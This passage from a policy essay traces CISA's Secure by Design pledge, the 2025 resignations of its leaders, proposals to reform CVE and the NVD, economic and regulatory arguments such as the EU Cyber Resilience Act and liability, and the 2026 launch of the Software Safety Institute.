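The House cybersecurity subcommittee discussed the initiative on December 5, 2024, with witnesses from Google, Fortinet and other companies. The record, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Design vs. Default* (2025), shows that members of both parties supported the initiative's aims but disagreed about whether its voluntary nature was a strength. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman, said it had worked because it was voluntary, which let companies adopt the principles at a speed that suited their business. He feared that the government would lose their cooperation if it imposed requirements they couldn't meet, especially since many already faced duplicative rules.

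Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the full committee, pointed out in a written statement that the initiative had no enforcement mechanism. He said Congress should examine the limits of voluntary programmes for technology that hospitals and federal networks depend on. Eric Swalwell, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, warned that "secure by design" could become a marketing buzzword.

Garbarino had good evidence that companies liked the arrangement. More than 250 had signed, and it's unlikely that so many would have volunteered for something with penalties. Cable made a similar point to The Record, saying that the goals had to be ambitious but companies also had to feel comfortable committing to them. The pledge's popularity is weaker evidence that products became safer, though, and a pace that suits a company's business may be too slow for its customers. CISA's advisors had argued in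 2023 that commercial incentives were behind the other causes of insecure software.

A voluntary pledge is also likely to attract companies that already take security seriously. Several of the signatories that reported progress sell security products, so they have a commercial reason to look careful. Trend Micro's Jon Clay told The Record that the signatories were "a very small fraction of developers in the world". An expert quoted by ISMS.online expected many software providers to stay out unless they faced market or legal pressure to join. However, a few large companies have a lot of customers. Microsoft began requiring multi-factor authentication for administrators of its cloud services in October 2024, which protects far more people than a similar change at hundreds of small companies would.

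Bugcrowd praised the pledge's goals but complained of a "troubling accountability gap", because many signatories had shared no tangible progress after six months. It wanted CISA to publish an annual progress report and thought lasting change might require regulation or purchasing rules. Bugcrowd would gain from mandatory disclosure programmes, but its complaint fits the small number of reports Cable counted.

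There was also no agreed way to measure success. Cable said that CISA could track CVE records and disclosure policies itself, but had no single source of data on default passwords or on the reduction of whole classes of vulnerability, so it depended on what companies published. *Security by Design in Perspective* (Ghaffari-Tabrizi, Sherman and Rosenzweig, 2025) analysed how to define, measure and standardise the concept more clearly, and still highlighted metrics as a challenge. Ghaffari-Tabrizi works for Google, which signed the pledge and helps to fund the publisher, Lawfare, but the conclusion doesn't obviously favour Google. An earlier Lawfare paper found considerable agreement on what security by design means and less on security by default. The pledge's seven goals partly answer the criticism by replacing a broad concept with specific subjects, but they set no common scale for comparing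 companies.

*Calibrating Secure by Design With the Risks Faced by Small Businesses*, from Lawfare, raises a different objection, arguing from empirical evidence that guiding small businesses towards more secure configurations matters more than eliminating vulnerabilities. A criminal who has an employee's password can often log in to the company's email if multi-factor authentication is off, and rewriting the email program in Rust would not prevent this.

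The objection is strong against putting memory safety first for these customers, but weaker against Secure by Design as a whole. Secure by Default is largely about configuration, as are the pledge's goals on multi-factor authentication and default passwords. CISA would add that a small business shouldn't need much guidance if the product arrives with the right settings. The pledge's scope is a bigger problem because a small firm may well depend on a cheap router or a consumer product, and companies made no promises about those.

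### The resignations and what followed

Zabierek and Bob Lord announced their resignations in separate LinkedIn posts on Monday, April 21, 2025, and neither gave a reason. According to CyberScoop's *Multiple top CISA officials behind ‘Secure by Design’ resign*, Zabierek said leaving was "not an easy choice" and called the initiative one of the most meaningful experiences of her career. She wrote that a government-led call to action had become a global movement and she looked forward to continuing its momentum.

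Zabierek and Lord left while the Trump administration was shrinking the agency. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem wanted a "more nimble" CISA with a narrower mission, and earlier that month staff had received offers to leave. Neither advisor said whether they had accepted one, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign*. Eric Geller (2025) reported in *CISA workforce cut by nearly one-third so far* that by June CISA had lost about 1,000 people, nearly a third of its workforce. The week before the resignations, a leaked memo had suggested that CISA would stop supporting the CVE programme, which one of the pledge's goals depends on. CISA extended the programme's contract within hours, for about 11 months. None of this establishes why the two advisors left.

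Bridget Bean, the acting director, told CyberScoop that CISA continued to urge companies to make products secure by design instead of passing the cost of poor design on to consumers. She said the agency's approaches would evolve but its commitment to the principles was "steadfast", and she thanked Lord and Zabierek for helping to lay the foundation.

The work continued for a while under that name. In June 2025 Kirk Lawrence, the initiative's programme manager, said at a conference that CISA would produce a business case for Secure by Design within about six months. Nextgov/FCW's *Secure by Design is just the start, CISA official says* describes the business case as talking points that the leader of a technology project could use to win over senior executives. Lawrence called "executive buy-in" one of the principles CISA had advocated from the beginning, but the 2023 guidance had objected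 to that phrase. His approach may be more realistic about how companies work, but it gives the job of persuading executives back to the people Zabierek wanted to relieve of it.

President Trump also issued an executive order that month changing some of the Biden administration's cybersecurity policies. It required the National Institute of Standards and Technology to set up a consortium by August 1 to develop guidance on secure software development. The institute's framework already recommended addressing security during design.

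CISA has kept working on several of the pledge's subjects. In July 2026 it published guidance on vulnerability disclosure programmes with the NSA and agencies from Japan, Britain and the Netherlands, according to Jamison (2026) in *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*. In September it published a white paper on improving CVE records. Starks (2026) reported in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* that experts were sceptical, partly because CISA had not released the baseline figures needed to judge any improvement. They also said that CISA had not dealt with the identifiers for software products, where Cable had seen room for improvement two years earlier.

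How much of the pledge remains is less clear. CISA's web page still invites companies to sign, but the agency has moved the 2024 announcement to an archive of material that may not reflect current policy. It released a four-year strategy in October 2026 while still recovering from the staff cuts (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*). A week later the acting director, Nick Andersen, sent senior staff a memo on priorities for the fiscal year. They include reducing "systemic vulnerabilities" (Geller, 2026, *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action*), a goal broad enough to include Secure by Design. CISA has had no permanent director in Trump's second term. Trump nominated an executive from the software company Palantir in November, but Geller (2026) warned in *Trump picks Palantir cybersecurity executive to lead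 CISA* that the nomination could face steep odds in the Senate.

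## Her economic argument and the Software Safety Institute, 2025 and 2026

Three months after they resigned, Zabierek and Lord joined the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank with its own Secure by Design initiative. Zabierek became senior vice president for the future of digital security. In a LinkedIn post that MeriTalk quoted in July 2025, she traced the harms she works on to "decisions baked into the systems we rely on every day". She wanted to shift responsibility from individuals to the structures that shape outcomes. The Institute for Security and Technology has since listed her as a senior adjunct advisor, and she also founded LZX Consulting.

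### A successor to the CVE programme

Zabierek's main publication there was about CVE, which had nearly lost its funding the week before she resigned. She wrote it with Lord and Nick Leiserson, the think tank's senior vice president for policy and a former White House cyber official. In *CVE at a Crossroads*, Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek (2025) recall that before the programme began in 1999, each security tool had its own name for the same flaw. A database called one 1991 file-sharing flaw "nfs-guess" and a scanner called it "NFS file handle guessing check", so defenders had to work out from the descriptions that the two were the same. They fear that confusion could return if governments lose faith in a programme funded by a single US agency.

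They propose a Global Vulnerability Catalog with an international board and several funders. It would take over the existing records and do little besides assigning identifiers and maintaining the catalogue. Governments would build their own services on top of it, as CISA already does with its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting and federal agencies must patch. Keeping these functions apart makes it less likely that a government will refuse to take part because the catalogue interferes with its own regulation.

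Under this plan, the United States would have to give up some control. CISA has argued that CVE needs a neutral steward and that CISA is the right one. Other governments may not see a US agency as neutral, but they would also have to start paying under the plan, and CISA has not published the programme's budget. CISA was still in charge in September 2026, when it released its white paper on better CVE records. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*, reports that the white paper suggests measures such as the share of records that meet defined criteria, but sets no targets or deadlines.

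Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek also complain that vulnerability records are hard for buyers to use. Many records leave out the product or the affected versions, or give them as free text that software can't match reliably. A school district comparing two payroll programs therefore can't look up every known vulnerability in each. The number of vulnerabilities would mislead it anyway, but their root causes would be useful. If a program has had SQL injection flaws every year for five years, its maker probably patches them one at a time.

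### Why buyers can't reward security

Zabierek explained why this information matters in her November 2025 interview with The CyberWire. She said secure software is technically possible, since developers already know how to prevent many common flaws. She thought software companies were acting rationally in a misaligned market, not that they were inherently bad, which makes the problem at least as much economic as technical.

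Zabierek argues that the market is misaligned because software is a credence good, a product whose quality buyers can't judge before or after using it. Her examples of credence goods were surgery and car repairs. After a repair, a driver may not know whether the mechanic fixed the car. A meal or a Broadway show is an experience good, which customers can judge once they have had it. Clothing is a search good, which shoppers can judge before paying by feeling the fabric and reading the label.

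Suppose the school district would pay $10 more per employee for a payroll program that resists SQL injection, and building one costs the maker an extra $4. Both would gain if the district could recognise the safer program, but every maker promises security. If the district thinks only one promise in five is true, it will pay only $2 more, so an honest maker can't recover its $4 and does better to spend the money on features that customers can see.

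Zabierek wants to turn software into an experience good, and eventually a search good, by giving buyers criteria and benchmarks. CISA's Secure by Demand questions were an early attempt at this. Another is the guide to assessing software security that the nonprofit CIS publishes with the industry group SAFECode. It helps developers, customers and professional assessors look for measurable evidence of good practice.

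The theory fits software fairly well, but not every part of it is a credence good, since buyers can check some of the Secure by Demand answers themselves. A dishonest mechanic knows whether he replaced the part, but a software maker may not know how many flaws its product has, and better disclosure can't reveal flaws it hasn't looked for. It's also hard to see how security could become an experience good. Customers learn something about a product when they suffer a break-in, but those who haven't had one may just have been lucky.

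More information may not be enough even if buyers can get it. Consumer Reports helps people choose products, yet its *Memory Safety Convening Report* describes memory unsafety as a threat that neither user behaviour nor consumer choice can solve. Buyers also have little reason to pay for other people's safety. If criminals take over a cheap home router and use it to attack a hospital, the router's owner may never notice, so even a perfectly informed buyer might still choose the cheap router.

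### What made planes and cars safer

Zabierek's model for changing the market comes from other industries. She told The CyberWire about an exhibit on safety by design at Seattle's Museum of Flight. Flying used to be very dangerous, she said, but became one of the safest ways to travel because industry and government, under pressure from customers, systematically studied crashes and defects to prevent them at scale. She thinks cars, food and medicine followed a similar path.

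Crash investigation did a lot of this work in aviation. After two Comet airliners broke up in 1954, British investigators put a fuselage in a water tank and pressurised it repeatedly until it cracked from metal fatigue, which other manufacturers could then design against. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but can only recommend changes. The Federal Aviation Administration can make a repair compulsory and must approve a new airliner's design before airlines can fly it. So the lessons of a crash are applied to every plane of that type, whether or not its maker and owners volunteer.

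The US government has tried investigating software security failures the way it investigates transport crashes. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2022, examined the theft of government emails from Microsoft and concluded that Microsoft could have prevented it. But the board could not compel companies to give evidence, and the department dismissed its members in January 2025.

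With cars, the causes are harder to separate. In 1966, when about 5.5 people died for every 100 million miles Americans drove, Congress gave the federal government power to set car safety standards. The rate is now below 1.5. But it had been falling for decades before the law, and better roads, drink-driving laws and emergency medicine all helped. The courts also became stricter. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a federal appeals court held that a carmaker must take reasonable care to protect people in a crash, even if the car's design did not cause it. Under a similar rule for software, a maker could not avoid responsibility just because a criminal carried out the attack.

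The comparison with planes and cars is weaker because attackers look for another weak point after engineers fix the first one, while metal fatigue is not deliberate. This is a serious problem for any promise that software will become as safe as flying. It matters less when developers eliminate a whole class of vulnerability, because an attacker can't exploit SQL injection flaws in a program that has none.

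The maker of a cloud service may change it several times a day, so it is hard to approve a design once and rely on that approval. Constant updates also let the maker fix every customer's copy at once, which is much easier than recalling a million cars. With open-source parts, a software maker may depend on an unpaid volunteer who owes it nothing, whereas an aircraft manufacturer buys its parts from suppliers under contract. The software maker still chooses what to put in its product, so it seems fair to hold it responsible for checking those parts. Holding volunteers responsible would probably just lead to fewer volunteers.

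### Europe's binding rules

Aviation and carmaking both had binding rules, and the European Union has now adopted them for software. Since September 2026, its Cyber Resilience Act has required makers to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, with an early warning due within 24 hours of learning about it. When the act applies in full from December 2027, makers will also have to ship products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and in a secure default configuration, and provide free security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

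Much of the Act requires what Secure by Default recommends, with penalties for failing to comply. The Act also covers the routers and consumer devices that CISA's pledge left out, though it mostly excludes cloud services that aren't part of a product. Buyers won't have to judge security for themselves, since products must meet the requirements to be sold legally in the EU. But the makers of most products may assess their own compliance, so their customers will depend on regulators to catch false claims.

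The law exempts noncommercial open-source projects from most duties, and a company that uses their code in a commercial product has to check it. Even so, the Open Source Security Foundation has been preparing its community for the law and announced new compliance resources in October (OpenSSF, 2026).

Liability would instead let people who suffer harm sue the maker. DFRLab's *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (2024) notes that people have long proposed liability for markets where buyers can't protect themselves through their purchases, which is how Zabierek sees the software market. Liability also addresses harms that information doesn't, because the maker has to consider victims who never chose the product.

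The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. Teplinsky (2025), in *Dancing on the Third Rail*, classes it as strict liability, meaning a victim has to show that a defect caused the damage but not that the maker was careless. The directive compensates individuals for injuries, damaged property and lost personal data. It doesn't compensate companies for lost business, so a hospital that had to close for a week after a ransomware attack would not be compensated.

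American proposals mostly depend on a standard of care, which defines how careful a maker has to be. Teplinsky asks whether one standard can fit every maker and lists effects on competition and innovation among the complications. A strict standard could be expensive for a five-person company. If the standard were vague, courts would have to decide after the harm was done how much care it required.

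In 2023, Easterly had called for limits on liability disclaimers. Zabierek did not mention liability in the CyberWire interview. She proposed better information and better incentives, which would be compatible with liability but don't require it.

### The Software Safety Institute and AI

Zabierek and Lord launched the Software Safety Institute on November 9, 2026. In *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*, DiMolfetta (2026) presents it as the next stage of the work behind the pledge. In *Introducing the Software Safety Institute*, Zabierek and Lord (2026) say they will measure the state of software security, try to change market forces and policy incentives, and raise the public's expectations of software makers. They don't specify which policies they favour. The institute is a nonprofit that depends on donations, and they ask for money and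 partners in the launch post.

Zabierek and Lord base their case for starting now on AI. They write that the defects AI is finding "aren't new", have been in products for years, and belong to classes that topped the lists 20 years ago. Much of the current advice is for customers to install updates faster, follow hardening guides and use AI to fight AI. Zabierek and Lord accept that none of this is wrong, but say that it makes customers work ever harder to absorb the cost of defects they didn't create, and that it can't keep pace.

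The volume of reports supports the point about pace. Mascellino reports more than 67,000 CVEs in 2026 by September 18, about 250 a day, and a projected 96,000 for the year. Jericho (2026), a vulnerability database specialist who looks beyond CVE, writes in *VDB Woes* of thousands of vulnerabilities a day. AI doesn't explain all of the growth, because annual submissions had already risen 263% between 2020 and 2025. But first-quarter submissions in 2026 were a third higher than a year earlier, and CISA said AI tools were adding to the pressure.

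These totals can't confirm that the defects are old, since they don't show when a programmer made each mistake or how many of the flaws AI found. Some individual cases fit the claim, but companies tend to publicise their most striking finds. Anthropic, for example, reported in April 2026 that its Mythos model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In 2024, Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a memory safety defect in the database program SQLite before the code reached an official release. The defect was new but of a very old kind, and a better process for writing code could have prevented it too. The claim about classes is therefore probably more reliable than the claim about age, and it matters more to the argument.

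AI is also likely to create new defects. In their 2025 paper, Leiserson and colleagues noted that AI models were speeding up programming, while the security of the code the models wrote had improved only marginally. They expected the number of vulnerabilities to rise in the short term. This strengthens the case for prevention, but it also means that fixing decades of old mistakes would not be enough.

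The best reply to Zabierek and Lord is that AI makes repairs cheaper too. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has said that AI can strengthen security and speed up responses, and it wants to replace periodic patching with continuous, automated vulnerability management. In the 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, competitors' AI systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 a task. If AI can also reliably translate old C code into Rust, the most common objection to memory-safe languages becomes much weaker.

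This is a strong reply to the claim that patching can't keep pace, at least for cloud services, where the maker can install a fix itself. It is weaker for a hospital that has to test every update before installing it on medical equipment. Cheaper repair also doesn't settle who should do the repairing. A maker with access to the source code can use AI to remove a whole class of vulnerability, while most customers can only use it to manage patches. If anything, lower costs give makers less excuse for leaving vulnerabilities in their products.

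Several responses to AI in 2026 involve more coordination. In June, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced Akrites, a coalition to defend critical open-source software. Its members include Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The US government has started a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities called Gold Eagle. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts considered the government's promises about it overblown, but said it could help organisations decide what to patch first. That would be useful to customers, but Zabierek and Lord consider this kind of help insufficient.

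### The institute's first work

The institute began with *The Bug We Let Live*, a multi-part audio documentary on why memory safety defects have lasted for decades and what it would take to eliminate them. The first episode marked the 30th anniversary of "Smashing the Stack for Fun and Profit", a 1996 article in the hacker magazine *Phrack* that taught readers how to exploit buffer overflows. Zabierek and Lord interviewed its author, who writes as Aleph One, as well as the former NSA cybersecurity director Rob Joyce and the security specialists Adam Shostack and Tarah Wheeler. The documentary may help with their aim of raising public expectations, though buyers can't use it to determine which product is safer.

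Their other early project returned to vulnerability records. NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which adds details such as severity scores and affected products to CVE records. NIST has struggled to keep up. In April 2026 it gave up its goal of fully analysing every CVE and began concentrating on the most dangerous, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST shifts National Vulnerability Database to risk-based triage* (2026). The next month the Commerce Department's Inspector General found significant operational and governance failures, according to ITIF's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for Growing Cyber Risks* (2026). NIST then asked the public for ideas, including which parts of the work AI could do.

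In *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek propose four structural changes, all of which would make software makers responsible for the quality of vulnerability records. In the launch post, Zabierek and Lord say the core problem is a lack of accountability when someone creates a record, not a shortage of capacity to process it afterwards. Just Security's *NIST Can’t Keep Up. The Whole Digital Ecosystem Will Soon Feel It* argues instead that the problem is US underinvestment in a public good.

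Both diagnoses are plausible. NIST's backlog began when a staffing contract lapsed in 2024, so money matters. But a maker knows which versions of its product contain a flaw, and it is wasteful to pay government contractors to work this out later. Still, makers can't supply every record, since outside researchers create some and many open-source projects have nobody to do the paperwork.

The harder problem is whether makers would be honest about how serious their own flaws are. Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek argued in their 2025 paper that customers and researchers would notice a maker that kept understating its flaws, because the database is public, and that the damage to its reputation would probably outweigh any short-term gain. This is hard to reconcile with the view that software is a credence good. Customers who can't judge a product's security will struggle to tell whether its maker has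 scored a flaw too low, so the check would depend on outside researchers and on someone publicising what they find. The paper suggests publicly funded dashboards for this, which would bring back some of the government spending the plan is meant to save.
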